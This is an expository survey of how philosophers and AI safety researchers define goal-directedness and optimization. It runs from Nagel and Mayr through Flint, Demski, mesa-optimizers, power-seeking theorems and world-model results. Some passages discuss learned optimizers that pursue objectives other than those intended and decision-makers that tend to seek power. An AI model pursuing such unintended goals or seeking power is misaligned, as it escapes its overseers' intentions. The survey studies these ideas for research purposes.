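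Nagel was not sure that goal-directed behaviour could be sharply distinguished from other behaviour. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes an earlier passage in which Nagel leaves open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. Before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, but stopped when physics improved.

### Programs and history

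If present behaviour doesn't determine a system's goal, its origins might. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if it is guided by an evolved program, mainly instructions in DNA. The program exists before the process starts, so the future does not have to cause the past. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex also follows a program but doesn't persist towards anything, and that people recognize goals without ever seeing a program. Okasha finds the second objection unconvincing, because how we detect a property is separate from what the property consists in.

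Larry Wright defined goals and functions in terms of why a behaviour or trait exists. On his account, an animal does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and occurs *because* it tends to do so. Similarly, an organ's function is the effect that explains why the organ exists. Natural selection explains most organs. Hearts, for example, exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, so a system's history can determine what it is supposed to do even when it fails.

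The goal suggested by an organism's behaviour can differ from the function that its history gives that behaviour. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights show that they are keeping the light around them constant, which Wright called the goal. He took the function to be keeping their oxygen supply steady, since oxygen levels normally vary with sunlight. Okasha notes that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but accepts that a goal and a function can differ even though they usually coincide.

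Nagel objected that Wright modelled natural selection too closely on a conscious agent's choice. Defenders of the behavioural approach can add that a torpedo assembled by accident would chase ships as well as a manufactured one. We may be able to learn what a system is for from its history of selection, but how strongly it pursues a goal depends on how it works now.

### Guidance by larger fields

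The biologist Daniel McShea keeps plasticity and persistence but looks for their cause outside the system. *Upper-directed systems* (McShea, 2012) describes the common feature of goal-directed systems as an entity that moves within a larger structure that directs it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves through the field of sound around its target. It can start anywhere in the field, and if it strays, the sound can still guide it back. McShea applies the same account to thermostats, embryos, people and evolution. Babcock and McShea argue that explanations of goal-directed systems need such fields as well as mechanisms, because mechanisms alone have not made sense of these systems.

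The marble is an obvious test because it too moves within a larger field, gravity in the bowl. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, locates goal-directedness at intermediate levels of freedom, where local influences tend to make an entity wander but the larger field still directs it. A marble that rolls straight down has very little freedom, so it would be at most a marginal case. But in one of Bedau's examples, the bowl floats on a pond and waves rock it. The marble then wanders and returns, yet it is hard to see why the waves would give it a goal.

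Non-existent goals are also difficult for McShea's account. An alchemist may search for the philosopher's stone, but the stone doesn't exist, so it produces no field to direct the search. McShea tentatively extends the account to human wants and purposes, in which case the alchemist's desire could direct the search. But the account would then rely on something inside the person, much like the older theories that explain goals by intentions.

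Recent philosophers of biology also disagree about how widely the concept should apply. McShea includes the evolutionary process itself among seemingly goal-directed systems, whereas Okasha holds that Darwinism allows goals only for the products of evolution, not for the process. Okasha also doubts Nagel and Mayr's shared assumption that goal-directedness is a natural kind whose clear cases everyone can already recognize. One reason is that biologists seldom use the term in their ordinary work. If the doubt is justified, there may be no single property for feedback, plasticity or fields to explain.

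## Optimizing systems as robust convergence to a small target

Nagel wanted to keep a marble in a bowl from counting as goal-directed. Flint's definition from 2020 includes the marble as a weak case of optimization. According to *The ground of optimization*, an optimizing system

1. tends to evolve towards a target set of configurations,
2. does so from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and
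3. still tends towards the same target set if something perturbs it along the way.

A configuration covers the whole physical system, including any person or machine that does the optimizing. Let T be the target set, B the basin and F^t(s) the configuration that s turns into after time t. The first two conditions then amount to

T ⊂ B, with T much smaller than B, and F^t(s) approaches T for every s in B

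Flint does not specify how much smaller T has to be. The system also does not have to reach T exactly. The ball that halves its distance from the lowest point every second never reaches it, but is still an optimizing system.

### From a square root to a tree

Flint's first example is a short program that finds √2 by gradient descent. The function (x² − 2)² is zero at √2 and positive on either side, and its slope is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

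x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

The slope at 1 is −4, so the first step moves the estimate to 1.004. After 100 steps it is about 1.29. If someone then uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 5, the next two steps bring it down to 4.54 and 4.20, and 500 steps after the interruption it is within about 0.0002 of √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a central variable while they were running, but this one just takes longer to converge.

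Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store as an estimate, but the actual basin is smaller. A small negative estimate leads to −√2, and an estimate of 0 stays at 0 because the slope is zero. With this step size, an estimate above about 22.4 overshoots by more each time and never converges. Positive estimates up to 15.8 do converge to √2, so the program still fits the definition.

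The second example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, a power source, materials, a blueprint for a house and a reason to follow it. Left alone, this system moves towards configurations that contain the house. If an intruder takes down some walls at night, the builders put up new ones the next day. But if the intruder scrambled all the atoms in the chamber, there would be no builders left and no tendency to produce a house.

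A ball in a valley reaches the bottom even if someone pushes it on the way, but a barrier can stop it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target and the ball's possible starting positions are the same, but a capable robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint therefore considers the system with the robot more robust, and treats optimization as a matter of degree. The robot also introduces new weaknesses. Hardly any change as small as a flipped bit would stop a ball from rolling, but flipping a single bit in the robot's code might disable it, or might reverse a sign and make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

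The last example is a tree in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The target set contains every configuration with a fully grown tree, however its branches are arranged, and the basin contains every configuration with a viable tree or seed. If someone cuts the tree down at the base, it can grow a new trunk.

Flint also gives examples of systems that do not qualify. Billiard balls come to rest, but moving one while they roll changes where they all stop. A satellite knocked off course continues in a new orbit rather than returning to the old one.

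### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many ways, and how far, one can perturb the system without changing where it tends to go. Duality is the extent to which one can separate the optimizer from what it optimizes. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system.

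| System | Robust to | Separate optimizer | Smallest change of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| √2 program | Changes to the estimate, but not to the code | The code | Replace 2 with 3 to find √3 |
| Ball in a valley | Changes of position and speed | None | Reshape the valley |
| Ball with robot | Obstacles as well, but not damage to the robot | The robot | Alter a few memory cells |
| Tree | Loss of leaves, branches or trunk | None | Alter the DNA in all its cells |

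Flint gives two reasons not to call the tree's DNA the optimizer. Every cell has its own copy, so damaging a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell.

In the robot's case, the system tolerates changes to the ball much better than changes to the robot, but this kind of contrast may not identify the optimizer in an unfamiliar system. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a well-built AI should survive failed servers and corrupted data, yet still be the part that optimizes. Flint agreed that duality is not a good test for whether a system contains an AI.

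### How the definition differs from improbability

Yudkowsky measures how unlikely it is that chance would produce an outcome at least as good, whereas Flint asks whether the system would still reach its target after a disturbance. The two criteria can disagree in either direction. If billiard balls happen to stop in the pattern a spectator hoped for, the outcome scores many bits, but the table is not an optimizing system. Conversely, if a robot guards a ball in a valley where nothing blocks its path, the ball would almost certainly have reached the bottom without the robot. Relative to that default, the outcome scores close to zero bits, although the system is highly robust.

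In the comments, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. One can put this in bits:

log₂(|B| / |T|)

For the valley with eight equally large zones, this gives 3 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score for X7. If only the ball's position counts, it still gives 3 bits after the robot arrives, because the robot changes neither set. The score reflects the robot's effect only if the configurations also include barriers and other obstacles. The basin with the robot then contains many configurations that the basin without it lacks. The number therefore depends on how the observer counts configurations.

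### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposed two cases to test definitions of optimization. The first is a bottle cap, which some definitions would count as an optimizer because it confines the bottle's water molecules to a tiny share of their possible arrangements.

Flint takes the basin to be all configurations with the water inside the bottle. That is also the target set, so the system does not move from a larger set to a smaller one. If a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back.

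One reader objected that this makes the answer depend on an arbitrary choice of basin, because the basin could also include configurations with some water outside. It seems better to propose a larger set and check whether the system moves from there to the target. An ordinary capped bottle fails this check. Flint accepts that a container would pass if it were built to evaporate water spilled anywhere inside it and condense it in one central spot, much as a ball rolling downhill would.

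The second case is a person who works to make money and could not do so without a liver. Filan worried that Yudkowsky's definition might make the liver an optimizer for income. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that there is generally no answer to which part does the optimizing, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

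Filan responded that the liver optimizes for the stable internal conditions it helps maintain, but not for income. That seems right, and some of the earlier measures can explain why. If the person loses a job, the liver functions as before, so Bostock's comparison with a frozen component attributes none of any recovery in income to the liver. Flint's definition doesn't attribute optimization to components because it only classifies whole systems.

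### Whether perturbations add anything

Another commenter argued that the third condition is redundant. The second condition already guarantees convergence from every configuration in the basin, so a perturbation can prevent convergence only by moving the system out of the basin, which the definition allows. Without the third condition, the definition is roughly the standard concept of an attractor, and Flint acknowledges the close connection.

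The argument is correct for perturbations within the basin, but the third condition can still restrict the basin's shape. For example, a ball on a narrow ridge that dips in the middle rolls to the dip from any point exactly along the top. These points form a basin larger than its target, but the slightest push sideways sends the ball off the ridge. The system meets the first two conditions, yet its basin is not wide in the directions in which disturbances are likely. The third condition is useful if it requires this width.

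### Four objections

A program can also find √2 by setting the slope 4x(x² − 2) to zero, solving the equation by algebra and printing the positive root. It solves the same optimization problem as gradient descent, but it has no estimate that gets closer to √2 over time. The commenter who raised this objection noted that an optimization problem doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if the definition of optimization needed it.

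One reply is that the computer still moves through physical configurations, from many possible initial memory states to one that contains the answer. That gives it a basin, but it doesn't make the program robust, because overwriting an intermediate result would usually ruin the answer. Flint seems willing to exclude such cases, since he classifies a neural network that identifies a face in a single pass as an AI system but not as an optimizing system. Including both programs therefore requires looking at what they compute as well as how they respond to disturbances.

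The distinction also matters for programs that combine the two methods. A program might find a square root by repeated correction and then use it in a formula that solves a larger problem directly. The program converges on the square root but not on the solution to the whole problem.

*A goal of keeping things as they are.* Suppose a highly capable AI wants only to keep a chess set in its present position for as long as possible, and loses interest once anything disturbs the pieces. The AI's basin is the same as its target set, so it fails the definition for the same reason as the bottle cap, even though it might go to great lengths to protect the chess set.

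Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible never reaches a target configuration, because a higher speed would always be better. Flint notices the same problem with the person making money, since a bank balance has no maximum.

Several commenters wanted to replace the target set with a utility function or an ordering. Flint worried that every system would then qualify, because there is always some ordering in which the system moves up. The counterexample was a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing happens in response, so only an ordering that ranks all the rock's configurations equally seems to fit. Flint conceded that a version with orderings might work if it included a measure of how tightly the ordering constrains the system.

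The two approaches are more similar than they look, because an ordering also defines a series of target sets, each inside the last, such as all configurations above 100 kilometres per hour, then all those above 200, and so on. A traveller who keeps accelerating enters these sets one after another, but there is no smallest set in which the journey ends.

If configurations are counted atom by atom, no closed system meets the definition, because the target set is larger than the set of starting configurations. The entropy of a closed system reflects how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its large-scale state, and it tends to increase. A commenter gave the example of a mushroom that grows from spores in a sealed box. There are more ways to arrange the atoms into a grown mushroom than into the spores and soil it came from.

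Flint discusses entropy in connection with another problem, that every sealed system eventually runs down. One proposed remedy is to assume an external power source, and the other is to require convergence only up to some time T. The time limit doesn't answer the commenter, because the count for the mushroom is wrong from the beginning. An external power source could help if heat can also leave the box, but then the system is no longer closed.

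The alternative is to count only large-scale features. As a ball settles in the valley, the number of zones it could be in falls from eight to one, while friction spreads heat among atoms whose arrangement is not counted. The ball then still qualifies as an optimizing system, but so does a metal bar whose temperature evens out, since a uniform temperature is one of countless possible distributions. Flint had excluded the universe as a whole because nearly all its microscopic configurations are already close to maximum entropy, which leaves hardly any difference between the basin and the target.

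### Tests in the Game of Life

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, tried to make Flint's ideas exact in Conway's grid of live and dead cells. They call any state of the board a pattern. To ask what a pattern p would do in other surroundings, they insert it into another pattern c, the context, which gives a combined board c(p). Their definition of robustness is then:

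p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in C, the board that starts as c(p) eventually reaches a state in P

Here P is the target set, and the contexts in C represent the disturbances. The basin of attraction is the largest set C for which this holds. The disturbances must all be on the board from the start, but they can take effect later. For example, a context may contain a glider that hits the pattern after a thousand generations.

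Krakovna and Kumar found counterparts for several of Flint's examples. A block, four live cells in a square, resembles the bottle cap because it only stays as it is. A glider resembles the satellite because it does not recover its path after a collision. They compare an "eater" to the ball in the valley because it absorbs gliders that arrive along a suitable path and then returns to its original shape, so many different boards end up with the eater alone. The counterpart of the ball with a robot would be a hypothetical eater that moves around looking for patterns to consume.

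They first thought that the empty board was also an optimizing system, since a few scattered live cells soon die out and leave it empty again. They withdrew the example when they realized that every finite pattern is robust in this way if the extra cells are far enough away. A commenter was willing to accept this consequence and compared it to two planets about to collide 20 light years from Earth. The universe as a whole converges on their collision whatever people on Earth do. The commenter suggested treating such independent parts as separate optimizing systems.

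The exact definition also offers a way to handle the AI that guards a chess set. Krakovna and Kumar mention a stricter version in which the board must eventually reach P and remain there. If P contains the states with the chess set in place, an unguarded chess set meets this condition only in contexts where nothing will disturb it. A guarded one meets it in many more contexts, so the guard makes a difference even though the chess set never moves.

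Krakovna and Kumar count a pattern as retargetable only if a small change makes it robust for a different target. Rotating a glider gun can send its gliders into any quarter of the board, and changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer can change its output. Whether these changes are small depends on the measure, because rotating a gun alters many cells but takes only a few words to describe. Krakovna and Kumar considered several measures of size, for changes and for sets of states, but did not settle on one.

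They suspect that robustness and retargetability may conflict, because any change that could be used to retarget a system could also happen by accident. For instance, a stray glider might alter the computer's input. But the conflict need not be general. Flint's robot copes with all kinds of obstacles around the ball, and only someone who can reach its memory can easily change its target.

### Attractors and temporary optimization

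Flint accepts that a black hole pulling in a galaxy's matter forms an optimizing system, and concludes that the definition is not yet a good account of agency. One critic wanted to add a learning requirement, under which an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, the critic argued, "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from AI risks.

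Dovetail takes a similar position in *Defining optimization*. It counts simple attractors as optimization, but a boring kind, and expects the more interesting systems to be agents. In *About this wiki*, Altair asks readers to treat such statements about optimization as Dovetail's opinion, because researchers in the field agree on little.

Dovetail also differs from Flint on ergodic systems, in which almost every trajectory eventually visits all regions and spends time in each in proportion to its size. If the eight zones of the valley formed such a system, the ball would spend an eighth of its time in each. Its long-run average on Yudkowsky's measure would be 1.09 bits, the same as for random draws. The system would never converge permanently, but the ball could still gain 3 bits by moving from X0 to X7 over an hour. *Defining optimization* concludes that optimization can be a temporary property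 of a trajectory, since the laws of physics are often ergodic, yet we regularly see what looks like optimization.

Dovetail's definition in *Optimization* allows this, because it requires only a trajectory that moves up a given ordering, not a basin or a final target. It covers the traveller who keeps accelerating, but also a ball that random jolts happen to carry upwards, if the ordering ranks higher positions above lower ones. Flint's third condition would exclude that ball, because after a push it would be no more likely to keep climbing than to fall back.

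## Selection, control and internal search

Flint's definition applies both to the program that corrects its estimate of √2 and to a thermostat that corrects the temperature of a room. The program's early estimates can be bad because only the last one matters, whereas the thermostat controls a single room, and the people in it feel every mistake. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that "optimization" refers to two different things, and that people who confuse them misjudge algorithms.

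Selection tries out or evaluates several options and keeps the best. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes to a candidate solution and evaluates each result. It keeps improvements and, especially early on, some changes for the worse, so it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre solution. It can return to an earlier candidate, and a candidate's quality doesn't depend on what the algorithm tried before.

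A controller steers along one actual path and cannot go back to try another. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its fins during a single flight. Every turn affects which later turns can still reach the target, and the missile gets full feedback only when it hits or misses.

Yudkowsky's measure suits selection better than control. Suppose a program uses simulated annealing to find a short delivery route with ten stops. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible routes. If 36 of them are at least as short as the one it finds, the score is log₂(3,628,800/36), or about 16.6 bits. The program defines both the possible routes and the objective, so two observers should agree on this number.

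For the missile, the alternatives are paths it did not fly. A hit scores about 20 bits against a baseline of random fin movements that would hit once in a million launches, but 4 bits against a baseline of locked fins that would hit once in 16. The observer may also have to infer the goal, since a controller need not contain a representation of it.

Demski calls the score for selection "fairly objective". It is not fully objective because adding useless options raises it, as with Armstrong's printer. When a programmer has chosen the options, that choice determines which ones count. Evolution has no programmer, and its natural space of options is all possible DNA sequences, only a tiny share of which have ever existed.

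### Where to draw the line

Demski has no formal definition of the distinction between selection and control but considers several criteria. Three cases show how well they work: a player at a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates (a "multi-armed bandit" problem), a chess program playing a game, and evolution.

| Criterion for selection | Slot machines | Chess game | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
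| Demski's own classification | Control | Control | Selection |
| Options get perfect evaluations | Control | Control | Control |
| Earlier choices don't affect later ones | Selection | Control | Control |
| Only the final result matters | Control | Control | Control |

Perfect feedback distinguishes selection from control in the slot machine and chess examples, but not in every case. Demski regards the usual method for training neural networks as selection, even though it works with noisy estimates of the error, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. The resources needed to get feedback do matter, though, because a search that has too few to evaluate any option before committing to it is pure control.

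The slot machines are a counterexample to the criterion about later choices. Pulling a lever doesn't change any machine's payout rate, but the player keeps every win and loss. If one machine pays out 60% of the time and another 50%, each pull of the worse one costs a tenth of a payout on average, so the player has to weigh finding out which machine is better against playing the one that looks better so far. If the player only had to name the better machine at the end, this would be a selection problem.

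This suggests that selection is optimization where only the final result matters. Demski considers this the best of the criteria, but evolution doesn't fit it. Natural selection is a clear example of selection, yet every generation has to survive, so it can't produce a million useless generations before a good one. Evolution also fails the other criteria, because survival depends partly on luck and a species that spreads changes the conditions for others.

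Demski ends up suspecting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. A chess program needs both analyses. In a real game it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many imagined continuations. It is a good selector if it finds moves that its own model rates highly, and a good controller if it wins. If the model overrates bishops, a more thorough search makes the program better at keeping bishops but not necessarily at winning.

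Selection also produces controllers, as when engineers train a robot in simulation or evolution produces an animal. A sophisticated search algorithm must also control its own search, because it cannot recover the time an evaluation takes. If evaluations take long enough, planning which option to test next may be worthwhile.

### Searching a map or the territory

Wentworth (2021), in *Search in Territory vs Search in Map*, thinks it is more useful to ask whether the options are in the world or in a model of it. A route planner searches a model of the roads, while a thermostat acts directly on the room.

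The same algorithm can do either. Suppose someone wants to pick from a pile the heaviest rock that weighs no more than a reference weight. They can compare the rocks on a balance one at a time, discarding those that are too heavy and keeping the best so far. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on them. The spreadsheet takes more work but can answer many questions, including ones nobody had thought of when they weighed the rocks.

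With 1,000 rocks, searching the unsorted pile takes at least 1,000 comparisons for each new reference weight. Sorting the rocks first takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, after which each search takes about ten, so sorting saves comparisons overall after about ten searches. The sorted list is a kind of map. It can be wrong if the scale drifts, and someone may still pick up the wrong rock at the end. It also helps only with searches by weight, not with searches by other qualities such as beauty.

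This division classifies evolution differently. Demski's account treats it as selection, but here it counts as searching the territory because it tests real organisms. Some readers doubted that the division is sharp, since a map is also a physical object, and a missile may follow satellite positions most of the way and its own sensors at the end. One reader also complained that Wentworth had not explained what "search" is, which is a serious problem when optimization is defined as search.

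### Optimization as internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The paper is concerned with cases where training, itself an optimizer, produces a neural network that is also an optimizer. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

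A bottle cap does not meet this definition because it runs no search, although its designer did. Thermostats, plants and balls in valleys meet Flint's definition but not this one, which is much narrower. This definition also includes some systems that Flint's leaves out, such as a planner that thoroughly searches a badly wrong map and never gets near its target.

Hubinger and colleagues examine a system's internals because its behaviour during training can fit more than one objective. Suppose an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

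"Risks from Learned Optimization" assumes that search gives a system coherent objectives, but says in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this. Demski objects that the paper's definition of an optimizer ignores powerful controllers. A network could steer strongly towards a bad outcome without comparing any plans. It would not plot against its makers, but it could still do severe damage.

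Whether training produces search should depend on the task. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a network trained on it has no need to search. For harder tasks, Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model in which optimization power is the number of times a process halves the set of possible policies (rules for choosing actions). Training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Producing a network that can itself supply x bits by searching costs f(x) of the training bits, and training divides the rest evenly among the situations. Each situation then gets

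(P − f(x))/N + x bits

Take P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x² as an illustration.

| Kinds of situation, N | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Search hardly matters in the uniform environment but provides all the optimization in the most varied one, because the network can apply its whole search to the situation it is in. The sum is valid only if the search doesn't use bits to rule out policies that training has already excluded. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

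Other training pressures may favour either search or ready-made rules. A program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze, so training that favours short programs favours search. Training that penalizes long computations favours ready-made rules instead.

### Search that accepts any goal

*Searching for Search* (2022) points out that people often plan by working with constraints. They seldom list complete plans and evaluate each one, which is the process the word "search" suggests. Nearly any plan for a distant trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, so a traveller can think about these steps before choosing a destination. Similarly, a chess player may look for threats first, since every good plan has to deal with them.

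A general-purpose search is a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. It need not list candidates along the way, but it must be retargetable, meaning that the same machinery will pursue a different goal if given one. Flint's notion of retargetability concerns how small a physical change redirects a system, whereas here the change is just a new input.

Even a system that only ever has one goal can benefit from a procedure that takes the goal as an input. A planner looking for a route from Lisbon to Warsaw might first find one from Lisbon to Paris and then one from Paris to Warsaw. It can use the same procedure for both legs if the destination is an input, but a procedure with Warsaw built in couldn't plan the first leg.

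Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem about a much weaker kind of retargetability. Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it, and if it goes right, it can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so a player who maximizes utility survives in twice as many cases as it dies.

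In general, let θ be the setting that directs a decision rule, such as a utility function, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B, n times over, if every θ that makes it favour A has n permitted rearrangements that make it favour B, and all the resulting settings are different. Then, among the rearrangements of any θ,

(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A)

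The proof works by counting, matching each setting that favours A with n settings of its own that favour B. In the example, A is death, B is the two fruits and n is 2. Because staying alive leaves more outcomes available, Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power.

The theorem covers far more than optimizers. A player who picks one of the three outcomes at random counts as retargetable, because they survive two thirds of the time whatever the utilities are. So does a player who always picks the worst outcome, but not one who always chooses death. The theorem therefore can't distinguish systems that pursue goals well from systems that don't pursue them at all. When Turner and Tadepalli apply it to machine learning, the retargetable system is the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces an agent. The agent itself may be impossible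 to redirect. As with POWER, the result counts rearranged goals, so Thorstad's objection that behaviour depends on an agent's actual goals also applies.

### Heuristics and the meaning of "search"

A chess program can look up a memorized reply or work one out by searching. If both methods give the same replies, the programs play equally well, but only the one that searches is an optimizer by the structural definition. Hubinger and colleagues expected many networks to be collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it once.

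*Searching for Search* gives further reasons to expect heuristics in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, so the number of consecutive steps in a single pass is fixed. Each layer runs only once per pass, so a network that needs the same evaluation at several stages has to learn it separately for each. These limits apply only within a single pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning can continue from its own intermediate results, so it can search for many more steps.

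It is also unclear what counts as search. An image classifier narrows a vast number of possible images down to one label, layer by layer, but few people would call this search. Researchers disagree even about whether evolution and gradient descent are search. Finding one solution among 2^N candidates takes N bits, and *Searching for Search* suggests asking where those bits come from. They need not come from comparing candidates. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Their concepts apparently leave out most of the arrangements that never occur in play. If concepts reduce 2^40 candidates to 2^10, they supply 30 of the 40 bits before any comparison begins.

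General-purpose search avoids this difficulty, but it is defined only by its input, a goal, and its output, a plan. An enormous table that listed a plan for every goal would therefore qualify. This makes it another definition of behaviour, although it was meant to describe internal structure.

### Whether behaviour reveals structure

The dispute would matter less if systems that behave like optimizers nearly always had the same internal structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls this a "pre-formal conjecture" and traces its recent history to a short 2019 post by Garrabrant. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) made it better known.

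Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) proposes three parts for the structure of an agent: a model of the world, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results. One would run every policy in a wide range of environments, discard those that perform badly, and see whether the survivors have these parts. The environments have to be varied because, if they were all mazes without loops, a policy without these parts could always succeed by following the left-hand wall.

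Look-up tables are the obvious counterexample. A table can match any policy that performs well by listing the same action for every possible sequence of observations, and it does no planning. But such tables are huge. With two possible observations per step, the twentieth step alone needs about a million rows. Altair therefore limits the length of a policy's description, hoping that a short policy can perform well only if it has some structure. The desired theorem would give the minimum agent structure a policy must have, given its length, its performance and how long it has run. Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms are still undefined.

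Flint replied to Wentworth by describing an agent to which any such theorem might not apply. At each step it samples several possible models of the world and adjusts its plan slightly, giving more weight to the models that fit the evidence better. Eventually it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like. But its memory never contains a model that represents its overall beliefs, and someone reading its code might not be able to separate modelling from planning. Flint's agent generally needs more computation, so it may still be true that *efficient* agents keep the two apart.

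Flint also gave the example of a virus that steers a population into coughing. Another commenter answered that an unchanging virus does not do this robustly, since people develop immunity and invent vaccines. An evolving virus can keep up, but it is hard to locate a world model or a planning process in evolution. Having a world model and a planning process also does not guarantee that a system can steer the world. Flint pointed out that a very general planning program, connected to real sensors and motors, would be too slow to do anything interesting.

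### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about one of the three parts. Their agent receives a goal made up of successive subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The greatest number of subgoals in a sequence is n, the goal's depth. The agent must achieve every goal up to this depth with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If P is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, one can then compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

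|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose pressing a worn door handle opens the door 30% of the time. The agent has to press it 20 times, and its first action commits it either to at most k openings or to more than k. For k = 5, "more than 5" is the better bet, with a 58% chance of success. For k = 6, "at most 6" is better, with 61%. An observer who sees only the agent's first actions can infer from the switch between these values that the door opens on roughly 6 of 20 presses.

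With P = 0.3 and δ = 10%, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and 0.007 for depth 10,000. For rare events, the bound is larger relative to P. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 100 is about 0.005, five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about the event.

The proof assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely, with at least two actions and probabilities that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes anything irreversible, such as the destruction of the agent. The result also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

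They tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random movement, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantees for them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was now the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%.

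Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes also showed that goals with two alternatives are enough, with an error that shrinks like (log n)/n. But the proof for partly hidden worlds relies on an optimal agent that picks the better bet with its first action and then moves at random until the bet is settled. This works even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slowness were penalized.

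*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and covers anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of approximate transition probabilities. They prove that the agent's choices encode these probabilities, not that the agent plans with them. A look-up table that made the same choices would encode the same model. The theorems therefore support the idea that capable, general agents must have information about their world, but don't show that such agents have a planning module or a separate representation of values.

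### Evidence from inside networks

To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look at its internal activity. Strong play alone is poor evidence that a network plans, because many of the best chess and Go programs have combined a learned network with a hand-written tree search. Agents with no built-in planner are more relevant, and Richens and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 as signs that some of these agents learn to plan anyway.

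A common tool is the probe, a simple model trained to predict some feature of the situation from a network's internal activity. *Searching for Search* discusses probes that could predict "king safety" inside AlphaZero, a chess program. This doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses the concept, because the probes may be detecting something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board.

A stronger test is to alter the internal representation and see whether the network acts as if the board had changed. But it is hard to make a network treat the king as safe without disturbing its other concepts. A negative result is not conclusive either, because a probe that looks for candidate moves could miss a search over threats.

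## What the observer has to choose

Anyone who probes a network for signs of planning must first decide what counts as a plan and which goals to look for. Similarly, an observer who measures behaviour must choose a target, a way of grouping outcomes and a baseline. Two careful observers who choose differently can report different amounts of optimization for the same system.

### Targets named afterwards

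Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence of heads and tails. Every particular sequence has a default probability of 2^−30, so an observer who names this one as the target afterwards can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization. Choosing the target after seeing the outcome makes any system look like a perfect optimizer for exactly what it did.

Yudkowsky discusses the coin in *Measuring Optimization Power* and proposes a test based on the length of messages. It takes some bits to state a target, and doing so is only worthwhile if it shortens the description of what happens by more than that. If T is a target with default probability P(T), and L(T) is the number of bits needed to state it, then

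net saving = −log₂ P(T) − L(T)

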